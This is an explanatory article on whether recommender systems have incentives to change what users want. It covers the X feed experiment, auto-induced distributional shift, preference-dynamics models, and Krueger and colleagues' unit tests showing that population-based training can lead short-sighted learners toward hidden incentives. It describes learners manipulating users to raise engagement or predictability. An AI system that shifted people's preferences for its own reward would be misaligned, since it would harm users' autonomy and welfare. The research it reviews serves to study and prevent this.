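# Recommender systems and the incentive to change what users want

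## What does it mean for a recommender to change what its users want?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items (videos, posts, articles, products) to show each user. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on one such system, the feed on X (formerly Twitter). About 5,000 American users were randomly assigned to one of two feeds for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. One feed listed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first, and the other was X's algorithmic feed, which adds posts from other accounts and reorders everything. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and their views became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.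 The shifts were modest. For instance, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. People who moved in the opposite direction showed no comparable change.

A recommender can change the people who use it. Much of the research on why it does so concerns the suspicion that changing users can raise its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise that score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

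### How a recommender learns

Most commercial recommenders run the same basic loop. The system narrows a huge pool of items down to some candidates, and a model predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply to or keep watching each one. The system combines those predictions into a single score for each item, shows the user the highest-scoring items (researchers call the displayed list a slate) and records what the user does. An automatic procedure then trains the model on that record, adjusting it so that its predictions fit the responses better, and the loop starts again. X describes its "For You" feed in a similar way. The feed collects posts from followed accounts and from across the platform, a neural network predicts the probability of each kind of response, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

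The record covers only items that the system showed. If a user would have loved a documentary but was never shown it, the record won't show that. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on models that alter what they predict, gives the parallel case of a bank whose later data covers only the loans that its earlier model approved.

In this loop, the system treats the user's responses as evidence of what the user wants, and it also tries to maximize them. Researchers call these responses, such as clicks, likes and watch time, engagement. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic study of users who band together to promote content, shows how easily the two roles can be confused. The paper calls its table of users' ratings "revealed preferences" in most of the analysis, and it adds up the same numbers to get the payoff of a platform that values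 engagement.

The double role would be a fairly mild problem if people's tastes never changed, because more clicks would usually mean a better match between items and people. But when the items themselves can change tastes, clicks may also rise because the system has changed what people want, and a click count can't distinguish the two. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on standard engagement metrics, so long as the user stayed engaged.

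Even with fixed tastes, engagement is an imperfect guide to what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts that make them angry, click on things just to find out what they are, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. An explicit "like" is better evidence of value than a click. Platforms know this, so many also use other signals in ranking (*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2022). They choose engagement signals that they expect to indicate value to the user, the platform or some other party, but no signal does so in every case.

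### Preferences, welfare and considered wishes

In the formal models, "preferences" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item as another list, $x$. The value of engaging with the item is $u_t^\top x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the only topics are sport and politics, and a user has $u_t = (0.8, 0.2)$. A pure sports story, $x = (1, 0)$, scores 0.8, and a pure politics story, $x = (0, 1)$, scores 0.2.

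To link these scores to behaviour, Carroll and colleagues assume a standard choice rule from economics, the conditional logit. When items are equally prominent in the slate, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$, where $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow scores. With $\beta = 1$ and only those two stories on offer, the user picks sport about 65% of the time. If $u_t$ has become $(0.2, 0.8)$ some weeks later, the user picks sport from the same slate about 35% of the time. In these models, a preference shift means that the user responds differently to the same slate.

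Researchers don't observe $u_t$ directly. They infer it from choices, which works only if the choice rule is roughly right. Carroll and colleagues concede that what they call preferences is "a latent for instantaneous behavior", meaning a hidden quantity that accounts for what a person picks right now, and that it poorly captures what the person wants over the long run.

It also differs from the person's welfare, or how well off they are. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. In their model, a platform that sincerely wants to please its users can make them worse off by giving them more of whatever they consume, even if nobody's tastes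 change.

Field evidence points to the same gap. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them. The Netflix study *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much extra engagement recommendations produce, but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare because the mechanisms behind the extra viewing could affect welfare differently. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation.

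What users want can also differ from what they would want on reflection. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposes that recommenders should aim at "informed and deliberative preferences", roughly what people would want if they had good information and had thought it over. Someone who comes to enjoy jazz because a music service kept playing it may be delighted by the change, while someone who now watches two hours of outrage a night may wish it hadn't happened. Both are preference shifts, and $u_t^\top x$ can rise by the same amount in each, so a shift alone doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

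Researchers do not always keep these concepts separate. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, state that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. That may be harmless in a simulation, where one hidden variable stands for all of them, but the differences matter when interpreting experiments. The X study, for example, surveyed people about their political attitudes. A person's opinion of the Ukrainian president could change without affecting which posts they click, and their clicks could just as easily change without affecting that opinion.

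### A news feed as a decision problem

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, to reason about a system that acts repeatedly on the same person. The model has five parts, which Kasirzadeh and Evans fit to a media feed roughly as follows.

- The state, $S$, is what the system has on record when it must choose. For a news feed it might be a table of the user's clicks in each of several categories over the last hour, the last six hours and the last day.
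- The action, $A$, is the article or bundle of articles that the system recommends.
- The reward, $R$, is a number that rates the outcome, typically clicks or likes.
- The transition function, $T$, gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

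The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A good policy, by the lights of the model, is one with a high expected value of

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $R_1$ is the next reward, $R_2$ the one after that, and so on. If $\gamma = 0$, everything after the first term vanishes, and the best policy simply shows whatever has the highest chance of a click now. Researchers call such a system myopic. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a click ten steps after the next one counts for about 0.35 of an immediate click; if $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 0.90. Systems that maximize the longer sum perform long-horizon optimization, usually by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a policy by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow.

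There are good reasons to want a long horizon. Take a reader who clicks on football stories every morning. A myopic feed will serve football until the predicted click rate drops. A long-horizon feed might accept a lower chance of a click today to try a story about astronomy, because the response would show more about the reader's tastes and improve later recommendations. But the sum also rewards a story that makes the reader keener on a topic for which the platform has plenty of articles, because it counts later clicks the same way whatever caused them.

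The state in this model is an incomplete record of a person. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform and have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records for the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. An accurate model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's actual interests, which affect the user's next response and which the recommendations may change. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw these links as a causal diagram.

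### When the data shifts, and who shifted it

Machine learning typically assumes that the data a model receives after training comes from the same fixed source as its training data. Distributional shift is any departure from that assumption. Some shifts have nothing to do with the model, as when a crash-prediction system trained on summer data encounters snow, an example from Krueger and colleagues. They call a shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it receives auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). A larger and mostly separate literature studies the same phenomenon under the name performative prediction. Fybish and Susnjak open with the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as a likely defaulter. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

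For recommenders, ADS takes two main forms. Let $x$ be the user who arrives and $y$ be what that user clicks. In covariate shift, the mix of users, $P(x)$, changes. For example, an outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The recommender's measured performance can then improve even though no individual has changed their mind. In concept shift, a given user's responses, $P(y \mid x)$, change. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate afterwards, and presumably makes them more interested in such stories.

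Totals can't separate the two. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of partisans, who click on 60% of the partisan stories they see, and moderates, who click on 20%. The overall click rate on those stories is 40%. If every moderate leaves, it rises to 60%. If every moderate stays and turns partisan, it also rises to 60%. Only data that follows the same people over time can distinguish these cases, and only the latter is a change in what users want. (The line is blurrier when $x$ includes a user's recent clicks, since a change of taste then shows up partly as a change in the description of the user.)

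Krueger and colleagues argue that ADS is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, when a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, so the system has changed its own data. This serves the designers' goal of reducing collisions. But a news recommender that changes its readers to make their clicks easier to predict has departed from its designers' goal, which was to predict the interests readers already had.

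### Effect, incentive and learned strategy

Discussions of manipulative feeds tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim of effect is that a system changes its users. Testing it requires comparing people who used the system with similar people who didn't, and random assignment is the best way to get that comparison. Almost any system will have some effect. Carroll and colleagues note that any recommender policy will influence preferences to a degree, and in their simulation users' tastes drift even when the system chooses its recommendations at random.

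A recommender has an incentive to change what its users want if shifting them in some particular direction would get it more engagement than leaving them as they are. Whether it has this incentive depends on how it is scored and how people respond, and a system can have the incentive without ever acting on it.

The claim of learned strategy is that training led the system to change users because doing so raised its reward. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score, revealed if the learner would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a myopic recommender might be able to raise its score by changing its users, but its training never links today's recommendation to next month's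 clicks.

The X experiment is good evidence of an effect on political attitudes, but it doesn't establish an incentive to change them. Engagement and attitudes moved together, and the extra engagement might have come from posts that suited people better from the start. To establish an incentive, one would have to show that users with the shifted attitudes go on to engage more than they otherwise would have. Even then, the shift might be a by-product of ranking posts by their immediate appeal, or the result of a design choice. Gauthier and colleagues list platform owners' differing objectives among the reasons why feeds may differ in their effects.

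Showing that a recommender has learned to change its users' tastes requires varying the learner. One can hold the users and the scoring rule fixed, change only whether the consequences of earlier recommendations feed into training, and see whether their tastes shift more. This is straightforward in a simulation but very hard to do from outside a company. A negative result is also hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacked the capacity or training, because another way of scoring well worked better, or by chance. They built deliberately simple test problems, which they call unit tests, to rule out those explanations. Without such checks, a recommender that has so far left its users' tastes alone might start changing them after a seemingly harmless change to its learning algorithm, even if the metric stays the same.

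## When does changing a user pay better than serving them?

Suppose a feed shows one item at a time and chooses between two types. The user clicks on type A with probability 0.5, and nothing the feed does will change that. Type B starts at 0.3, but the user can acquire a taste for it, and each showing of B adds 0.1 to its click probability, up to 0.9.

If the feed shows B every time, the click probability rises by 0.1 per showing, from 0.3 to 0.9, and then stays there. Compared with A, the first showing loses 0.2 of an expected click and the second loses 0.1. The third breaks even, the fourth and fifth make up the loss, and every later showing is a gain. So B yields more expected clicks than A only over six or more showings.

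| How the clicks count | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Five items | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ten items | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Endless items, discount factor 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Endless items, discount factor 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Ten items, judged by the user's original tastes | 5.0 | 3.0 |

With endless items, B earns more than A once the discount factor exceeds about 0.69. In the last row, each B item is worth 0.3, the rate at which the user would have clicked on it before the feed changed their preferences. By that standard always-B is the worst option, even though it earns 38% more clicks than A over the same ten items in the platform's records.

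### What the payoff depends on

The user's tastes have to move in response to what the feed shows. If B stays at 0.3 forever, A wins over any horizon.

The new tastes also have to produce enough extra clicks to make up for the early losses. If the ceiling on B were 0.5, the feed would lose 0.3 of a click in the first two showings and never recover it. With a ceiling of 0.6, B takes six items to catch up, and the discount factor at which it becomes the better choice rises from 0.69 to about 0.81.

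Changing a user is worth more only if it gets more clicks than the best alternative, which may already be good. Suppose the catalogue also has a type C that this user already clicks on 80% of the time. Always recommending C gets 8.0 clicks over ten items, and always recommending B doesn't catch up until the twenty-first item. A platform with a huge catalogue that knows its users well therefore has less to gain by changing them, at least when their existing tastes are easy to satisfy. It gains most by changing the users it serves badly.

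Predictability matters too, in a way that depends on how the platform scores the system. Krueger and colleagues' example was a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its best guess about an A item is right half the time, and its best guess about a B item at the ceiling is right 90% of the time. But it would do just as well with an item that the user had come to ignore 90% of the time. A system scored on accuracy gains from making a person reliably bored, whereas a system scored on clicks gains only if the person is reliably interested. (Predictability still helps the second system indirectly, since it can only pick the item that a user will click on if it can tell which one that is.)

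Finally, training has to credit the learner's early choices with the later clicks. A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A forever. A long horizon may not be enough to prevent this. To learn that B gets more clicks overall, a system has to keep showing it through two rounds when its click rate is below A's and one when the rates are equal, and its records have to link the seventh click to the first showing. A system that tries B occasionally, sees a click rate below A's and gives up on it will never find the better strategy.

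### From the optimum to the learner

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) made an early version of the argument about real platforms in *Unknowable Manipulators*. They treat the algorithm that fills a social media feed as a reinforcement learner whose state includes an estimate of the user's mental state. They define manipulation as deliberately influencing someone's behaviour to benefit some objective, and sort it into three orders with the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. First-order manipulation is direct and its purpose is plain, as when the owner asks customers to buy another drink. Second-order manipulation is indirect but its purpose is still plain, as when the owner puts up pictures of people enjoying their drinks. Third-order manipulation is both indirect and hidden, as when the owner hands out free, heavily salted snacks.

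Like type B, the snacks cost the bar money now and pay off later by changing the customers. Albanie and colleagues imagine a feed doing the same to a student before exams. A simple system would advertise energy drinks late at night, and a more sophisticated one might disturb the student's sleep over several weeks because tired people buy more energy drinks.

They ran no experiments. They argue by analogy that a learner could find such strategies, citing, for instance, a system that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a game-playing system can restart the game any number of times, which a feed can't do with a person. Their real-world case is the companies that discovered by trial and error, during the 2016 US election, that targeted fake news brought in the most clicks. But those companies only needed to learn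 what people would click on that day and didn't have to change anybody.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the way for an algorithm to maximize clicks is to make users' preferences more predictable, rather than simply to show users what they already like, because it can then give them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so pushing users toward extremes can increase clicks. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's article *Social media*, which quotes him as saying that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", here the user's mind.

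Russell doesn't sufficiently support the step from extremity to clicks. Someone who never reads political news is also very predictable, but a feed with only politics to offer gets no clicks from them. The argument works only if extreme users are predictably interested in what the feed shows them, and more interested than the same people would have been in anything else it could have shown them.

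A more basic objection is that Russell conflates an incentive with a learned strategy. Changing users can be a good way to maximize clicks, as it is in the example above for any discount factor over 0.69. But it doesn't follow that the algorithms on real platforms have learned to do this, or that it explains why feeds look the way they do.

A commenter in the online discussion of *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a video about the evidence on YouTube, suggested a way to tell whether training selected a model because it changes users, without arguing over whether an algorithm can "intend" anything. The test is to ask whether training would have selected a model that showed less extreme political content if such content did not make people's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would have selected the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short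 term.

To apply the test to the two-item feed, we freeze the user's tastes, so that B stays at 0.3, and retrain. A long-horizon learner that used to show B will now show A, so the change in tastes was the reason for its choice. If B had started at 0.6, the learner would show B whether or not tastes changed, so the user ending up at 0.9 would not explain its choice. An observer who saw only the feed and the user's clicks could not tell these two learners apart.

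The same gap has led some advocates to soften their claims. In an essay urging work on aligning recommenders with users' interests, Vendrov and Nixon listed political radicalization among the side effects of maximizing engagement. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't depend on it.

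### A rule for how tastes move

In the two-item feed, we assumed that each showing adds 0.1. To reach more general conclusions, researchers need a rule for how a person's tastes respond to any item, and their conclusions depend heavily on the rule they choose.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule called biased assimilation. People who like what they see move toward it, and people who dislike it move away. The setup is the same as in Carroll and colleagues' model, with the user's preferences now written $p_t$, the item $q_t$ and the user's affinity for it $p_t^\top q_t$. Dean and Morgenstern give every list of numbers a length of one, so only its direction matters. After each recommendation, the preferences become

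$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1}\rVert}$$

The first equation multiplies the item by the affinity and by a step size $\eta_t$, which sets how impressionable the user is, and adds the result to the preferences. If the affinity is negative, the preferences move away from the item. The second equation scales the new preferences back to length one.

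Suppose a user has preferences $(0.6, 0.8)$ for sport and politics, the step size is 0.5, and the system recommends a pure sports story, $(1, 0)$. The user's affinity for the story is 0.6, so the update gives $(0.9, 0.8)$, which scales back to about $(0.75, 0.66)$. One story has raised the affinity for sport from 0.60 to 0.75, and five raise it to 0.98. A user who starts out mildly averse to sport, at $(-0.6, 0.8)$, would move away from it just as fast.

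Dean and Morgenstern prove that this happens in general. If the feed keeps showing the same item $q$, the user's preferences converge to $q$ when the initial affinity is positive and to $-q$ when it is negative. With a fixed step size, the preferences converge exponentially fast. If the step size shrinks over time, so that people become less impressionable as they see more, the preferences still converge, but more slowly.

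As a result, maximizing affinity becomes very easy, because the system only needs to find an item the user likes even slightly and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, the total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 at every step. For the sports story above, the shortfalls are 0.40, 0.25, 0.14, 0.07 and so on, which add up to about 0.92 however long the feed runs. If the system doesn't know what the user likes, it can try one item for a while, keep it if the reactions are positive on balance, and otherwise switch to an item pointing the other way. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of time.

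Under biased assimilation, engagement rises as the user changes, so the system can gain by changing them. But every item the user mildly likes leads to nearly the same total engagement, so the system has very little incentive to steer the user toward one rather than another. Where the user ends up may depend on which item the system happened to try first.

Earlier work with the same rule found that populations split into two opposite camps when everyone sees the same content. If a personalized system instead gives each user the closest available item, each user's tastes collapse onto that item, and people who differed in small ways become alike, especially if there are few items and many users. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It doesn't necessarily polarize the population.

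They therefore propose scoring the system on $p_t^\top p_0$, which measures how close the user's current preferences are to their initial ones. Repeating the item nearest to the user's initial tastes scores badly, because the user's preferences drift to that item and stay there. Choosing at random from a well-designed mixture of items does much better. If the items lie fairly close to the user's initial tastes, with some on each side, the right proportions make their pulls balance out around the starting point. With a shrinking step size, the preferences then stay near $p_0$, and regret against the new goal grows only logarithmically.

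The method needs a catalogue with suitable items and a good estimate of the user's initial tastes. The estimate is hard to get because each recommendation made to learn those tastes also changes them. Dean and Morgenstern work out conditions under which a system can still recover the initial tastes, but they assume that people's tastes follow the update rule.

### Moving users without looking ahead

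Under biased assimilation, a system can change what a user wants without planning ahead. If it always shows the item with the highest current affinity, it will settle on one item and shift the user's preferences toward it. The same happens in the two-item feed if B starts at 0.6. A myopic system shows B because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and after three showings the user's affinity for B is 0.9.

A myopic system can even change users in ways that lower its own score. People tire of things, so a type D might start at 0.6 and lose 0.05 each time the user sees it. The myopic feed shows D until it is no better than A, and the system's score falls because the user no longer enjoys D as much.

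Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind gave one of the first formal treatments of these loops in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They give the user a level of interest in each item, and call the interests degenerate if their distance from the starting point can grow without limit. In a simple version, next period's interest is $(1+k)$ times the current interest plus a constant. If $k$ is 0.1, interest in an item that keeps appearing diverges exponentially, whereas if $k$ is −0.1, it settles at a fixed level. So whether interests become degenerate depends on the user's psychology, and the recommender affects how quickly it happens.

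They then simulated a user whose interests do run away. Each click on an item shifts interest in it by a small fixed amount, and each time the user ignores the item, interest shifts by the same amount in the other direction. There were 100 items, the system showed five at a time for 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged 30 runs. They compared five recommenders:

- The *Optimal Oracle* knows which items shift the user's interest fastest and shows those, which by the researchers' reckoning maximizes long-run engagement.
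- The *Oracle* knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the top five.
- Two standard learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, start out ignorant and learn from clicks, mixing in less familiar items to find out more.
- The last recommender picks at random.

All five moved the user's interests. The Optimal Oracle was the fastest by far, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. The large gap between the Optimal Oracle and the Oracle gives a rough idea of what attention to the future adds. But even with the Oracle, which ignores the future, the user's top interests narrowed quickly to about five items, as they did with both learning algorithms.

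Some of this drift is an artefact of the measure. In the simulation, an interest of 5 means a click probability above 99%, so further increases add to the measured distance while barely changing what the user does. Jiang and colleagues also list as limitations that they treat items as independent and that no platform can observe interests directly.

In their model, an item does its damage by appearing repeatedly, so they recommend that the feed keep exploring at random and keep adding new items, which lets it cap how often any one appears. A steadily growing catalogue kept interests from drifting without limit under random choice and both learning algorithms, but not under either Oracle. A little randomness on its own could backfire. Adding noise to the Oracle sped up the drift at first, because it helped the system find the items that shift interests fastest.

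Jiang and colleagues assumed that their Oracles knew the user's tastes. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study a more realistic learner, a linear bandit. This common type of algorithm learns from the immediate response to each recommendation and assumes that the user's tastes are fixed. In the paper's model, tastes actually drift toward whatever the algorithm recommends. Lankireddy and colleagues replace the noisy step-by-step process with a differential equation that describes its average path, then look for the points where that path settles.

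Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what users like, despite its mistaken assumption. But users' long-run tastes depend heavily on how it balances exploring (trying uncertain items) with exploiting (repeating items that have worked). Algorithms that exploit more can polarize users. Engineers usually set this balance to make learning efficient, but it also affects what users come to want, even though the algorithm doesn't model its influence on them.

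A similar loop arises when a company simply retrains its model on fresh data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Part of the watch time comes from the video's quality and part from the prediction itself, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Say quality accounts for 6 minutes and each predicted minute adds 0.4 of a minute. A first prediction of 6 leads to 8.4 minutes of watching, so the retrained model predicts 8.4, which leads to 9.36. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 10, where it matches the watch time it produces.

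If each predicted minute added more than one minute, the numbers would grow without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions, if it is strong enough, prevents this, and that the model then settles on predictions proportional to quality, however strong its own influence. The proportionality relies on the influence being the same for every video, though. If a second video is just as good but each predicted minute adds 0.7, retraining settles at 20 minutes for it and 10 for the first. At no point does the model aim at anything except fitting the latest data, yet it ends up ranking the more promotable video higher. (Hardt's model has videos changing places on a page, and the visitors' tastes need not change for the loop to run.)

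### What psychology supports

These models make conflicting assumptions about how exposure changes preferences. In the two-item feed, showing people something they don't much like makes them like it more. Under biased assimilation, showing people something they dislike makes them dislike it more, and the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans also relies on users' views hardening when they see content from the opposing side. A feed could therefore profit from teaching a reluctant user to enjoy sport under the first assumption, but the attempt would fail under the second.

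*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) draws on experimental psychology. The effect closest to type B is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. It is well established (one review covered about 200 studies), though many of the experiments use meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. In a more relevant experiment, people saw pictures of made-up products with different proportions, and each extra exposure raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain per exposure fell to 0.03.

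Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of enjoyment to return to a baseline, weakens the incentive to change users' tastes. It can happen quickly. In one study, listeners' reported happiness with a song dropped by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in. In another, happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. If adaptation dominates, a platform gains little from giving a user a new taste, because the extra clicks fade as the user's enjoyment returns to its baseline.

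Curmei and colleagues also consider operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has rewarded them and less of what has punished them. In their version, users' preferences move toward content that is better than they had come to expect and away from content that is worse. They admit that this adaptation is strained, since the original theory is about behaviour, not preferences. In simulation, their rule makes users swing between enthusiasm and boredom, a pattern they did not find in the psychological literature.

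These studies are mostly short, and many rely on self-reported feelings, so they are weak evidence of what someone will click on after a year with a feed. They do give reason to doubt some of the more dramatic models. Curmei and colleagues object to rules under which interest in one kind of content grows without bound, because nobody's interest does. Jiang and colleagues had already shown that their theorems still hold if interest has a maximum, in which case "degenerate" means that interest drifts toward the edge of its range. But a user who ends up at that edge is hardly more plausible. Curmei and colleagues also criticize the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' work, who shift toward tastes they expect to be easier to satisfy. That rule comes from an existing theory of how people choose their preferences, and Curmei and colleagues complain that nobody asked whether it describes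 people using a recommender.

Even the milder rules of preference change can reward a recommender for changing users' tastes. In a simulation of mere exposure with 1,000 items, Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved, which pushes them further that way. For users with fixed tastes, it did worse than a standard method that provably gives the best trade-off between engagement and variety. For users whose tastes moved, it beat the standard method on both. A platform that measured engagement and variety would have seen both improve because the recommender was designed to shift what users wanted.

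Simulations like this one are easy to build but hard to compare. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a shared software tool for such work, surveys 15 simulation studies of recommenders and related systems. Twelve used software written from scratch, and each study of filter bubbles defined and measured them in its own way. To improve on this, Curmei and colleagues propose naming a psychological effect, writing it as a rule, simulating it to see what it predicts, and testing the predictions on data from a real recommender. They carried out the first three steps, and warn that their rules need testing on real data before anyone uses them to model a real system.

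## Why can a learner built to be short-sighted still learn to shift its users?

A myopic learner in charge of the two-item feed shows A forever, because its training gives later clicks no weight. Making a system short-sighted can therefore stop it from learning to change its users for gain, but Krueger and colleagues found in tests on very small problems that this can fail. When they added a second layer of training around a myopic learner, without changing the performance measure, some learners began to accept a worse result now in exchange for easier conditions later.

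### Hiding an incentive and removing it

Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some types of reader are easier to predict than others. This creates an incentive to drive away the readers who are harder to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive revealed if training would lead the learner to act on it, and hidden if it wouldn't.

To remove the incentive, the designers would have to change the site or the scoring so that losing those readers no longer helped. Hiding the incentive leaves it in place and works only if the learning algorithm does not respond to it. Researchers routinely hide incentives. For example, a model would do better on its final test if it memorized the answers, so researchers usually keep the test data out of training. But hiding an incentive depends on details of training that engineers may change for unrelated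 reasons, such as speed.

Neither approach stops a recommender from changing its users' preferences as a side effect, as the Oracle did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues think it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change preferences than an incentive to preserve them, because people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as hearing a persuasive argument.

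### A prediction test

The first of the two unit tests is a prediction problem. At each step the learner guesses two numbers, with no information to go on. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of $\sigma^2$ in one state of the environment and is always zero in the other. The learner's guess for the second number determines the next state. If that guess is above 0.5, the first number will be zero on the next step.

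Guessing just above 0.5 for the second number raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by $\sigma^2$ on the next step. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a learner that always guesses zero for both numbers has an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that guesses zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second has an error of about 1.25. The second learner does better by making its own problem easier, and it fails the test to the extent that it guesses above 0.5.

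Ordinary training passes the test. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts each guess in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. On average, this moves the second guess toward zero, and the calculation does not link that guess to the smaller error on the next step.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

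| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward on the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, cooperating loses 1/2 now and gains $\gamma$ from the next step, so it is the better choice when $\gamma$ is above 1/2. With $\gamma = 0$, the later gain has no weight, and the learner should always defect.

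A learner passes if it mostly defects, because cooperating with its future self stands for investing in a change to the environment, like showing B to a user who doesn't like it yet.

Krueger and colleagues gave the learner the simplest possible policy, a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The learner could not see its previous move. It learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it. They set the discount factor to zero. Without a second layer of training, these learners also passed the test, since they almost never learned to cooperate.

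### Selection among short-sighted learners

Training a neural network requires choices that the training itself doesn't make, such as the size of each correction (the learning rate). Engineers call these settings hyperparameters. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to tune them while training is under way:

1. Start a population of learners in parallel, each with its own initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and hyperparameters.
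2. Train each one for a set number of steps, called the interval.
3. Measure how well each one performs.
4. Overwrite the weak learners with copies of the strong ones, including both weights and hyperparameters. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%.
5. Randomly alter the hyperparameters and return to step 2.

Jaderberg and colleagues used this to improve game-playing agents, machine translation and image generation. Such methods are a form of meta-learning, in which an inner loop learns the task and an outer loop uses the results to decide which learners to build on. (A platform that tests several versions of its recommender on live users and keeps the winner is also running an outer loop of a kind.)

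In the prisoner's dilemma, population-based training leaves the inner loop as short-sighted as before. But by the time the outer loop compares the learners, each learner's rewards reflect the consequences of its own earlier moves. If a learner cooperates with a steady probability $p$, its average reward is $p$ for having cooperated on the step before, minus $p/2$ for cooperating now, minus 1/2, which comes to $(p-1)/2$. This rises from −1/2 for a learner that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. So the outer loop tends to rank cooperators first, even though the inner loop keeps pushing every learner toward defection. Because the outer loop copies weights as well as hyperparameters, it spreads the cooperative behaviour directly.

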